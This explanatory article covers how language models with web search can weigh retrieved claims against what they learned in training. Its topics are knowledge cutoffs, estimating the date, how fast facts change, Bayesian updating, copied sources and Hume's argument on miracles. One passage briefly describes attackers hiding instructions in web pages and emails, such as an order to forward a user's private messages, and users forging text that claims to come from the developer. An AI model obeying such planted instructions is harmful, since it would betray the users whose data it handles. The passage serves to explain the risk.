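# How Language Models Should Weigh Retrieved Claims About the Present Against What They Learned in Training

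## What are the two sources a searching model has to weigh?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn to do this from an enormous body of text. The company building the model eventually stops adding to that text, and people then use the finished model for months or years. Many models can also search the web while they answer, so an answer about the present can draw on two sources: what the model learned in training, which is broad but ageing, and the page it has just read, which may be newer but may also be wrong. When the two disagree, or when the page describes something that happened after the training text ends, the model has to accept the page's claim, report it with a caveat, or treat it as doubtful.

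### What training leaves behind

In pre-training, the first of two training stages, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or word fragment. The training procedure compares that prediction with the real continuation, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the real continuation more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. To continue "The capital of Australia is" correctly, a model needs parameters that favour "Canberra", so training stores a great many facts in the parameters without anyone entering them one by one. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, which Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights (another word for parameters).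 The model can recall this knowledge without a document in front of it, but has no reliable labels for where a fact came from or when it was last true.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic (2026) says it pre-trained its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large and diverse datasets for language ability, then did substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant with the intended values. During post-training, developers typically reward good answers or show the model examples of them. This teaches the model comparatively few facts about the world, but it shapes how the model behaves, including when it searches, how it expresses doubt and what it does with a page that contradicts its memory.

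A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, while the world keeps changing. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives cutoffs of August 2023 for Claude Opus 3, July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Such dates are less precise than they look. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately, though both are June 2026 for that model. On the same page, Anthropic promises not to retire the model before September 2027. By then, its training data will have ended more than a year earlier.

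### What arrives with the question

A model's context is everything it reads while answering: the conversation so far, any attached files, the results of any searches, and usually a system prompt. A system prompt is text that a chatbot's operator places before the user's first message, normally out of the user's sight. A model has no clock, but it can get the date from the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), as of May 2026 the prompt in the Claude apps supplied up-to-date information, such as the current date, at the start of every conversation. Software inserts the date into a slot in the prompt's text. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found one such slot a few lines from the end of the published prompt for Fable 5.1.

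Most of the examples here come from Anthropic because it was the only major AI laboratory publishing the system prompts of its chat products, according to Willison (2026) in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. However, Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes the version for some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions for chats with search turned on. One would expect the rules for handling search results to be in those unpublished versions.

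To search, the model writes a query in a form that the surrounding software recognises. The software sends the query to a search engine and pastes the results into the context, usually as titles, addresses and short extracts known as snippets. If a snippet looks useful, the model can request the whole page, often through a separate tool; Willison lists "web_search" and "web_fetch" as two entries among Claude's tools. The software adds the page's text to the context, and the model continues writing. Researchers call this process retrieval, and a retrieved claim is any statement that reaches the model this way. Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. It can remove information that a human reader would use to judge a page. For example, a snippet may omit the date, the author, or the line that marks an article as satire.

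### Four relations between a claim and memory

Suppose a model searches for a school's website and reads, "Anna Reyes is the head teacher of Northfield School." That sentence could have any of four histories.

- **The claim updates a superseded fact.** Reyes took over from Tom Hale last spring. The model recalls Hale, which was right at the cutoff and has since stopped being right.
- **The claim reports something wholly new.** The school opened after the cutoff, and the model recalls nothing about it.
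- **The claim corrects an error the model learned.** Reyes has had the job for ten years. The model recalls Hale because some of its training text was wrong.
- **The claim is false.** Hale is still the head teacher. The page's author mixed up two schools, or a pupil changed the page as a joke.

The sentence is identical in all four cases, so a model has to tell them apart using the page's date, its publisher, reports on other pages, and how often schools change their head teachers. Adding "new" before "head teacher" would suggest an update, but the pupil could add it too.

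Real cases can be harder to classify. According to Willison, the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was the current US president, inaugurated in January 2025, because the model would otherwise deny it. The statement seems partly to update a superseded fact, but it also partly corrects something the model had failed to learn properly, since by Anthropic's own list its training data ran to August 2025, seven months past the inauguration. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page with the English text of a prompt, contains a clearer example, in which the information is wholly new. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff at the end of May 2026. The prompt states that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on June 12 to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1, and adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice".

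The relation also depends on the model. A page from March 2026 may update one model but repeat what a later one learned in training. *ReCon* (2026), a paper on training models to handle conflicting evidence, therefore begins by asking each model the question without a document, to find out what it recalls. *ReCon* builds on an earlier dataset that distinguishes between inaccurate information, change over time, and words or names with several meanings. The last of these only resembles conflict. If there are two Northfield Schools, Hale and Reyes may both be head teachers, and the model should keep both facts. Some questions also have no single right answer. Augenstein distinguishes static facts, temporal facts that change, and disputable facts that depend on one's viewpoint. The four relations fit the static and temporal ones best.

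### Conflict with memory and its two neighbours

Researchers have mostly studied this subject under the name "knowledge conflict". *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and divided the conflicts into three kinds, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses.

A **context-memory conflict** is a contradiction between parametric knowledge and a retrieved claim or anything else in the context, such as when the page names Reyes but the model recalls Hale. Xu and colleagues give two main causes, outdated training data and misinformation in the documents. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) also identifies updated information as a prevalent cause. Neither of Xu and colleagues' causes quite covers a model that learned something false and then retrieves a correct page.

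An **inter-context conflict** is a contradiction between two things in the context, such as one page that names Reyes and another that names Hale. Its causes overlap with those above, since search results often include old pages and false ones. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes six types, including differences in time, perspective and level of detail, so two pages can seem to contradict each other without either being false.

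An **intra-memory conflict** is a contradiction within the model's parameters. The model answers "Hale" to one wording of a question and "Reyes" to another, typically because its training data contained both. According to *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), added context gives some control over a context-memory conflict but not over an intra-memory conflict. A model with an intra-memory conflict has no single remembered answer for a retrieved page to contradict.

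The word "memory" can confuse readers because many chatbots now have a "memory" feature that stores notes about a user. These notes enter the context as text, so they count as context under the definitions above. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise classifies a conflict between an AI agent's stored memory and its other instructions as a form of inter-context conflict.

None of the three kinds of conflict covers the whole problem. A report of something wholly new doesn't contradict anything the model recalls, and neither does a false report of an event after the cutoff. Either report may be surprising given what the model learned, but the model has no competing answer to compare it with. A model could therefore handle every context-memory conflict well and still judge news poorly.

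### Three responses and two errors

A model can do three things with a retrieved claim. It can **defer**, accepting the claim as true and answering accordingly. It can **flag** the claim, reporting it with its source and some statement of uncertainty. Or it can **resist**, withholding belief or rejecting the claim. Here, "accept" and "belief" describe only how the model answers and reasons, and imply nothing about an inner life.

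The prompt for Claude Opus 5 prescribes two of these responses to news from after the cutoff. The model is to defer to news that Anthropic supplies, such as the export controls, by confirming it "accurately and matter-of-factly". It is to mildly resist a claim about events after May 2026 that it cannot verify without search, by neither confirming nor denying it. Both texts might concern the same week in June, but they differ in who supplied them and whether the model can check them.

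A model can make two errors with a retrieved claim: wrongful rejection, which is disbelieving a true claim, and wrongful acceptance, which is believing a false one. Models have made the first error by taking real news for fiction. A blanket rule cannot reduce both errors. Suppose 100 retrieved claims contradict a model's memory, and 80 of them are true and 20 false. If the model accepts every claim, it believes 20 false ones, and if it rejects every claim, it disbelieves 80 true ones.

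| Rule | Wrongful rejections | Wrongful acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept the page | 0 | 20 |
| Accept if two pages agree | 10 | 6 |
| Accept if five pages agree | 50 | 1 |
| Always keep to memory | 80 | 0 |

The rules in the table get stricter from top to bottom. Any claim that passes a stricter rule also passes the looser ones above it, so tightening the rule can only reduce the number of claims accepted, both true and false. Lowering both columns requires evidence that separates true claims from false ones, such as the school's own staff list. How strict the rule should be also depends on the mix of claims and on the stakes. If 60 of the 100 claims were false, a strict rule would look much better, and naming a former head teacher does less harm than inventing a drug dose.

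Attaching the same warning to every answer doesn't solve the problem, because the user still has to decide which answers to doubt, and a uniform warning doesn't help them do that.

### A reader with only text

According to the Opus 5 prompt, the model should answer as a highly informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date. The comparison is useful but limited, because a language model has no independent access to the world. A person back from six months at sea could look at a newsstand, phone a friend and notice that prices had gone up. Current Claude models accept images as well as text, but somebody chose to supply those images too. If the model doubts a page, it can search again, but it will only get more pages. It therefore checks claims largely by comparing texts with other texts, some of which may copy one another.

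Unlike the returning sailor, a model also has to catch up again in every conversation. If it finds out in one conversation that Reyes replaced Hale, its parameters don't change, and it will recall Hale again in the next. Notes stored between conversations reduce this problem. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that Claude's memory feature is on by default for individual plans and off by default for team and enterprise plans. But a note returns as text in the context, so any false claim the model saved will return with it.

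News, honest mistakes and deliberate deception all reach the model through the same channel. Adversaries place false information on the web where retrieval will find it, as Xu and colleagues describe. A text's position in the context is some guide to its origin, since the operator writes the system prompt and strangers write web pages. But this can be faked, and Anthropic warns in its prompt that users can add text to their own messages that claims to come from the company. Attackers also hide instructions in web pages and emails, such as an order to forward a user's private messages. Anthropic lists this as a danger for models that read outside content. A simple policy against hidden instructions is to obey no orders that come from a page. No policy this simple works for false claims, because the model searched to find claims it did not already have.

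## How can a model tell what the date is and how far its knowledge has aged?

If a model learned in training that Tom Hale is a school's head teacher, a page naming Anna Reyes instead is easier to believe two years after the model's cutoff than two weeks after it, because Hale has had longer to leave. To account for this, the model needs today's date, its cutoff date, and a rough idea of how quickly facts of that kind change.

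### Two notions of the current year

A model can answer "What year is it?" correctly and still write as if the year were an earlier one. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found this in experiments mostly on small open models (*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, 2026).

One of their tests infers the current year from the model's verb tenses, without asking for it. The researchers gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and measured the probability of each possible next word. A higher probability for "was" and "were" indicates that the model treats 1960 as past, while a higher probability for "is", "are" and "will" indicates the present or future. They repeated this for each year in order and took the first year for which the present and future forms together were more probable than the past ones. They call this the associative current year,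 but "tense year" is a plainer name. In the other test, they asked for the year in ten wordings and averaged the answers. This average is the declarative current year, or the stated year.

On 13 base models (models that have had pre-training but no post-training), the tense year missed the end of the training data by ten months on average. An older method, which compares how well a model predicts text from different dates, missed by 2.7 years. Tense works well because it appears throughout the training text, and once 2019 is over, people write "in 2019 there was" far more often than "in 2019 there will be". In OLMo 2, an open model with two stages of pre-training, the tense year was 2021 or 2022 after the first stage, depending on the model's size, and 2023 or 2024 after the second. Counts of years and verb forms in the training text shifted in the same way.

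In post-training, practice at following instructions makes a model answer consistently when asked the year, and the years in the practice examples largely determine that answer. Before post-training, OLMo 2 gave different years for different wordings of the question, with averages between 2011 and 2016, and put only about 5% probability on its answers. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 to every wording, with 50 to 60% probability. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without any example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model still settled on one answer, but it was 2021. When they added a constant such as 200 to every year in the examples, the stated year moved by the same amount.

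The two notions also seem to rely on different parts of the computation. When the researchers copied a single component of the model's internal state from a sentence about one year into a sentence about another, the predicted tense changed to match. They found no equally consistent location for the stated year, because the parts that mattered varied with the wording of the question.

This makes it harder to update a model's sense of the date. The researchers tried to move a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to other years between 1900 and 2250, but no method reliably moved both of its notions of the date.

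| Method | Stated year | Tense year |
|---|---|---|
| Put the year in the system prompt | Exact for 94.6% of 351 target years | Exact for 1.7% |
| Fine-tune on text with shifted years | Within one year of all eight targets | Exact for one target of eight |
| Edit the weights for the stated year | Exact for all eight targets | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Edit the weights for tense | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight targets |

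The 94.6% came from a model fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt. A version without this fine-tuning stated the right year only about half the time. Larger models did better on tense, but unevenly. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated the prompted year every time, but the 27B model matched it in tense for 53% of the targets and the 9B model for only 1%.

The test is harder than ordinary use because it asks models to write as if the year were one as distant as 1910, while real dates usually fall a year or two after the training cutoff. Smaller shifts may be easier. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the small OLMo 2 switched tense at 2029, but when the prompt gave 2041, it switched at 2024.

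A date in the context therefore largely determines which year a model gives when asked, but it may not change the rest of what the model writes. Take a model whose training data ends in January 2026 and whose system prompt gives the date as December 5, 2026. Nearly everything it learned about the 2026 football World Cup describes it as a future event, so the model could easily write that the tournament "will" take place, more than four months after the final. A sensible remedy is for the model to reason explicitly from the date. Ten months have passed since its training data ended, so the World Cup is over, newer AI models have probably come out, and it should expect a search to find pages describing both in the past tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test this remedy, or whether an outdated tense year makes a model more likely to reject true claims.

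### Stated and effective cutoffs

Ten months is the right figure only if the model's knowledge ends in January, and developers' stated cutoffs are a rough guide to when it ends. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing later. A cutoff may describe only the pre-training text, while post-training data that the developer collected afterwards adds a small amount of newer information.

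Their example is an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When a system prompt put its cutoff in November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit.

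A model's knowledge can also become sparse well before its stated cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) looked for each model's effective cutoff, the date after which its answers get markedly worse. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from 2021 to 2025 news reports. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week, trying to choose ones that nobody could have answered before the event. One question asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. The tested models answered from memory, another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched the scores for sudden drops.

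| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Drops in score | Cutoff the model gave when asked | "I don't know" after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | Late 2023 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | July 2024 | 99% |
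| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | November 2023 | 13% |

For Grok-4 the stated and effective cutoffs nearly coincide. Claude Sonnet 4's score drops twice. It averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that different phases of training may have ended at different times. I think a gradual decline could also occur because people go on writing about an event for years, so a model trained soon after the event learns only from the first reports.

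The two kinds of cutoff that Anthropic lists can also be months apart. Claude Haiku 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives February 2025 as Haiku 4.5's cutoff, which is probably when the model's reliable knowledge ends.

Asking the model for its cutoff is no better. Most of the models in the table gave too early a date, and GPT-OSS-120B was two years off even when compared with its measured drop. One likely reason is that training data contains little about the last months before the cutoff. Another is that models copy September 2021, the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), because a great deal of later web text repeats that date. A model estimating its own cutoff should therefore guess later than its first answer.

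The last column shows how differently models behave beyond the boundary. The prompt told them to write "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Across all the models with a measurable drop, the share of these refusals after the boundary ranged from 13% to 99%. Gemma 3 4B attempted nearly nine in ten of these questions, with an average score of 0.14 out of 2, so most of its answers were made up. Refusals also make the boundary harder to measure, because a model trained to decline questions about anything after its stated cutoff can fail to answer about events that are in its training data. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and answered without search. Refusing often is the right behaviour in that setting, but it does not show whether the same model would accept what a page said about the event.

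### Newer facts that lose to older ones

A model can give outdated answers even about changes that happened before its effective cutoff. If a company changed its chief executive in 2021, the training text contains both names, and the older one may appear far more often. The model may then give the older name when a question mentions no date, even though it has stored the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) calls this parametric temporal conflict, a form of intra-memory conflict.

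They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from the open database Wikidata, including heads of government, chief executives and sports coaches. They then compared the probabilities that four small base models gave to the old and new names. With a plain question ("Who is the head coach of ...?"), the models preferred the older name about 54% of the time. In many of these cases, the model showed little sign of knowing the newer name. Among the records where it did know the newer name, 4 to 10% were true conflicts, depending on the model.

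Putting a date in front of the question produced the newer name in 61 to 81% of these conflicts, while an instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact produced it in only 15 to 42%. A specific date seems to help more than a general request to be current.

The 61 to 81% is less impressive than it sounds. A case counted as a conflict only if one dated wording ("As of 2022, who was ...?") already favoured the newer name, so we should expect another dated wording to work on many of them. The researchers also picked dates on which they knew the newer person held the post. Conflicts were only a small share of the outdated answers. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the older name in more than 4,600 records, of which 596 were conflicts. Attempts to detect conflicts automatically from the model's internal state did little or no better than chance. When the models wrote freely instead of comparing two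 names, no method consistently produced the newer name.

Still, adding the date to a question takes almost no effort, and a model can do it in its own reasoning before it recalls an answer. This can help only with changes from before the training cutoff, because the model learned nothing about later ones.

### Guessing the date when nobody supplies it

Chatbot operators usually put the date in the system prompt, but a program that calls a model directly may not. In that case, the date when the training data ends is a tempting but almost certainly wrong guess, because the developer still has to finish and release the model, and people then use it for a year or more.

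The gap is easy to calculate for retired models. The table combines retirement dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* with cutoffs from Anthropic and from Pęzik and colleagues, and measures each gap from the end of the cutoff month.

| Model | Cutoff | Release | Retirement | Cutoff to release | Cutoff to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 6 months | 28 months |
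| Claude Haiku 3 | August 2023 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 6 months | 32 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 2 months | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | November 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 3 months | 17 months |

If people used each model equally throughout its life, the average conversation would fall halfway between release and retirement. That midpoint is 17 months after the training cutoff for Opus 3 and 19 for Haiku 3, but 9 for Sonnet 4.5 and 10 for Opus 4.5. Use probably drops once a successor appears, which makes the average earlier. The average tends to be later for models that anyone can download, since no developer can retire the copies. Some of these models' knowledge is already old at release. Llama 3.3, for example, appeared a year after its stated cutoff, according to Pęzik and colleagues' list.

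A reasonable default is therefore to assume that the date is about a year after the cutoff, though the gap could be anywhere from two months to nearly three years. The current year is often later than the cutoff year. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 has a cutoff of June 2026. It released the model on November 9, 2026 and promises to keep it available for at least a year. If use is even over that year, about 85% of conversations will take place in 2027. If the model isn't given a date, it should guess 2027 and say that it is guessing.

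Pages in the context can improve the model's guess about the date. If a page describes something that happened in March 2027, the current date is March 2027 or later, unless the page is mistaken or fictional. The publication date at the top is weaker evidence, because site owners often change a page without changing its date. Paleka and colleagues found a search result dated January 14, 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize from that October. A lack of recent dates is only weak evidence that the current date is early, since most pages on the web are old.

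### How quickly facts go out of date

With an estimate of the elapsed time, a model can work out how likely a remembered fact is to have changed. The simplest calculation assumes a constant rate of change. Divide the elapsed time into n short intervals. The fact survives each one with a probability of about 1 − (rate × time)/n, so it survives them all with that probability raised to the power n. As n grows, this approaches exp(−rate × time). The probability of at least one change is what remains:

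**P(changed) = 1 − exp(−rate × time)**

Suppose, for illustration, that chief executives change at a rate of 0.14 a year, or about once every seven years on average. After nine months, the chance that the person the model remembers has left is 1 − exp(−0.14 × 0.75), or about 10%, before the model reads anything on the subject. A page naming a successor raises that chance by an amount that depends on how reliable such pages are.

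The model can make this calculation without knowing the exact date. If it knows only that between 2 and 16 months have passed, as over the life of Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaging over that range still gives about a 10% chance of a change. A wrong cutoff causes a larger error. On the day GPT-OSS-120B came out, the chance of a change was 13% when calculated from its stated cutoff and 24% from its measured cutoff.

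Even if each fact a model has learned is probably still correct, some facts in a large set are likely to be out of date. If a model has learned the names of the chief executives of 50 companies, five will be out of date after nine months, on average. If the changes are independent, the chance that all 50 are still right is about 0.5%.

The rate matters far more than the exact date, as these examples with illustrative rates show.

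| Fact | Changes per year | After 2 months | After 9 months | After 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical symbol for gold | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Capital city of a country | 0.002 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Chief executive of a company | 0.14 | 2% | 10% | 28% |
| A company's newest flagship product | 1 | 15% | 53% | 90% |
| A central bank's interest rate | 3 | 39% | 89% | Over 99% |

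A model's memory of a capital city is good enough for as long as the model is in use, so a page announcing a new capital needs strong support. A page that disagrees with the model's memory of an interest rate is unremarkable, because that memory is close to useless within a year.

Researchers began with coarse versions of this scale. FreshQA, a set of 600 test questions from 2023, separates answers that never change from those that change over several years and those that change within a year or so. It has a fourth category for questions with a false premise. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never". These classes describe the expected time until an answer changes, so a model could convert them into rates. For example, an answer that lasts five years on average has a rate of 0.2 a year.

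These labels are estimates, not records of how often answers actually changed. The language model Llama 3.3 classified each question 13 times, and its most frequent choice became the label. Graduate students who checked 240 of the questions agreed with the exact class 76% of the time. One of the paper's examples treats the chief executive of Twitter as a slow-changing fact. That is reasonable for companies in general, but Twitter changed its chief executive in 2021, 2022 and 2023.

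Piryani and colleagues also tested whether six fairly old open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, could pick the right class. The best one chose the exact class 52% of the time and the right class or a neighbouring one 79% of the time. A neighbouring class is often close enough in practice. For example, a model that is nine months out of date should look up an answer whether it lasts "a few months" or "a year".

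The assumption of a constant rate is a bigger weakness. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change every hour during the Games but never changes between them. Of the 4,031 questions, 1,121 have a rate that depends on circumstances. The formula still works for these if the rate summed over the whole period replaces rate × time. For a president with a fixed term, that sum stays near zero for years and then jumps on inauguration day, so a model that knows the schedule should use the schedule instead of an average rate. The tested models were poor at such adjustments. Given two contexts that implied different rates for the same question, Gemma 3 27B classified both correctly only 15% of the time.

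Some questions depend on the date without appearing to. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US standards and did not warn that its knowledge might be out of date. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. A model that checks the date only when a question contains a word like "current" or "latest" would miss this case.

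### When the error has a direction

The formula estimates whether a fact has changed, but not how. Tom Hale's successor could be almost anyone. The best score on a test, however, can only rise, so a remembered record is either still right or too low. In a field that improves quickly, much of what a model remembers will be wrong in the same direction.

Artificial intelligence is such a field. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. If a model's training data ended in December 2025, the best score in that data would be 40% at most.

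Such a model might try to correct for the delay by using forecasts from its training data, but most of these were too low as well. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it passed that score a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems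 to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too low. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's estimates often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster new one, which continued. Second, Todd had misread the early scores. On a steady logarithmic trend, doubling from 2% to 4% is as large a step as doubling from 10% to 20%, so a score that looks negligible may be only a few doublings from a high one.

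Some forecasts were accurate or too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared *AI 2027*, their own scenario of very rapid AI progress, with what happened. On measurable predictions, they found that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. For example, the scenario predicted a best score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The evidence supports expecting higher test scores and revenues than most older forecasts predicted, but not believing every claim of a breakthrough.

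A model should treat the state of a fast-moving field that it remembers as a minimum. Suppose the model with knowledge up to December 2025 retrieves a page from September 2026 that reports 94% on FrontierMath. That score is much more plausible than it looks next to a remembered 40% and a forecast of 32% for the end of 2026, because nine months have passed and AI had already beaten the forecast a year early. The model should be more suspicious of a page that gives the best score as 25%, even though that is closer to the figure it remembers, because the best score to date cannot go down.

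## How much should a report change what the model believes?

Using the rate-of-change calculation above, a model nine months past its cutoff can estimate about a 10% chance that a company has changed its chief executive. Suppose it then retrieves a page naming a successor. How far the 10% should rise depends on how often such pages appear when there has been a change and how often they appear when there hasn't. Bayes' rule combines these two frequencies with the original 10% to give the updated probability.

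### One report

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the odds before the report, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by the probability of the report if the claim is false.

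The figures in the next few examples are illustrative. Suppose an outlet reports 95% of real changes of chief executive, and wrongly reports a change at 0.1% of the companies that have not had one. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.001 = 950. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 950 gives odds of about 106 to 1, or 99%. Counting companies gives the same answer. Of 10,000 companies, 1,000 have a new chief executive. The outlet reports 950 of these changes and wrongly reports 9 among the other 9,000 companies, so 950 of its 959 reports are right.

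A careless outlet might report just as many real changes but falsely report one at 5% of the companies without a change. Its likelihood ratio is only 19, which raises the probability of a change from 10% to 68%. Among the same 10,000 companies, this outlet produces 950 true reports and 450 false ones. A model could reasonably defer to the first outlet but should flag a claim from the second.

The false-report rate matters far more here than the share of real changes the outlet reports. If the careful outlet missed 40% of real changes, a report from it would still raise the probability of a change above 98%. Coverage matters when a search finds nothing. If the outlet reports 95% of real changes and the search would have found its report, finding none lowers the probability of a change from 10% to about 0.6%.

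If an event has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, one report from the careful outlet raises this to only about 9%. Among 10,000 such possible events, one is real, and the outlet wrongly reports about ten of the others. As a rough rule, a source's false-report rate must be lower than a rare event's prior probability for one report to make the event more likely than not.

### Two reports, or one report twice

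A second report from an independent and equally careful outlet multiplies the odds by 950 again, raising the probability from 9% to 99%. But if the second outlet copied the first, it would have published the same thing whether or not the event happened. Its report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 9%.

Two reports are independent, in the sense that matters here, if one makes the other no more likely once we fix whether the event happened. They will still tend to appear together, since a real event prompts both. A common source destroys independence, and so does a shared press release or news-agency story. The loss is severe even when copying is only a possibility:

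| Chance that the second outlet copied the first | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 99% |
| 1% | 86 | 89% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 16% |
| 100% | 1 | 9% |

A model therefore gains more from finding out where a second page got its information than from finding a fifth or sixth page.

If sources are independent, even poor ones can together provide strong evidence. Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, argued in 1838 that enough independent witnesses can outweigh any improbability. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, the philosopher of science John Earman shows that each witness only has to be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't, as long as successive witnesses don't get steadily closer to being equally likely to report it either way. Suppose a source reports an event 90% of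 the time when it happened and 60% of the time when it didn't. If twenty-three such sources, all independent, reported an event with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, its probability would rise above 50%.

Earman nevertheless does not believe in alien abductions, which many people have reported. Their accounts often describe similar captors and medical examinations, which he attributes to their exposure to the same television programmes and media stories.

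When two sources agree on an arbitrary detail, it can mean that the detail is true or that one source copied the other. Suppose two careless sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 19, independently report that a company has a new chief executive. Together they raise a prior probability of 10% to about 98%. If they also name the same person, out of 100 equally plausible candidates, the odds rise another hundredfold, because two sources independently making up a name would rarely pick the same one. But if one source copied the other, the names would match even if the report were false. A shared mistake, such as an identical misspelling, is strong evidence of copying.

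### Hume's argument against miracles

Philosophers were arguing about improbable reports well before they had this arithmetic. The best-known argument comes from David Hume, in *Of Miracles*, which first appeared in 1748. Its target is religion, but most of its steps apply to any surprising report:

1. A wise person proportions belief to the evidence, weighing the observations on each side.
2. We trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts.
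3. Experience also teaches us which events are usual. When a witness reports an unusual event, these two bodies of experience oppose each other, and the report loses force in proportion to how unusual the event is.
4. A miracle violates a law of nature, and uniform experience has established the laws of nature. The evidence against a miracle is therefore as complete as evidence from experience can be.
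5. So no testimony can establish a miracle unless the falsehood of the testimony would be even more miraculous.

In the second half of the essay, Hume argues that no actual testimony has passed this test. No miracle has had enough educated, honest witnesses with reputations to lose. People enjoy wonder, so they believe and spread marvellous stories more readily than they should. The miracles of rival religions also count against one another.

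Hume was willing to believe some astonishing reports. If authors in all languages agreed that the whole earth had been dark for eight days in January 1600, and travellers brought back the same tradition from everywhere, he would accept it. But if all historians of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, returned a month later and ruled for three more years, he would suspect a trick, because people often deceive others and no one is known to have come back from the dead.

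Earman translates the argument into probabilities and concludes that little of it survives. On his reading, its conclusion is that testimony makes a miracle credible only if it makes the miracle more probable than not, which is true but leaves open when this happens. The argument therefore depends on its fourth step. If uniform experience gives a law of nature a probability of 1, an exception has a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could ever show that the law was wrong. Scientists do not reason this way. Physicists have observed huge numbers of protons without confirming that one has decayed, yet they still run experiments to look for decay. If the probability of an exception is merely tiny, good enough testimony can overcome it, and the dispute is about how small the probability is and how strong the testimony is. Hume still has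 defenders, including Fogelin (2003), in *A Defense of Hume on Miracles*.

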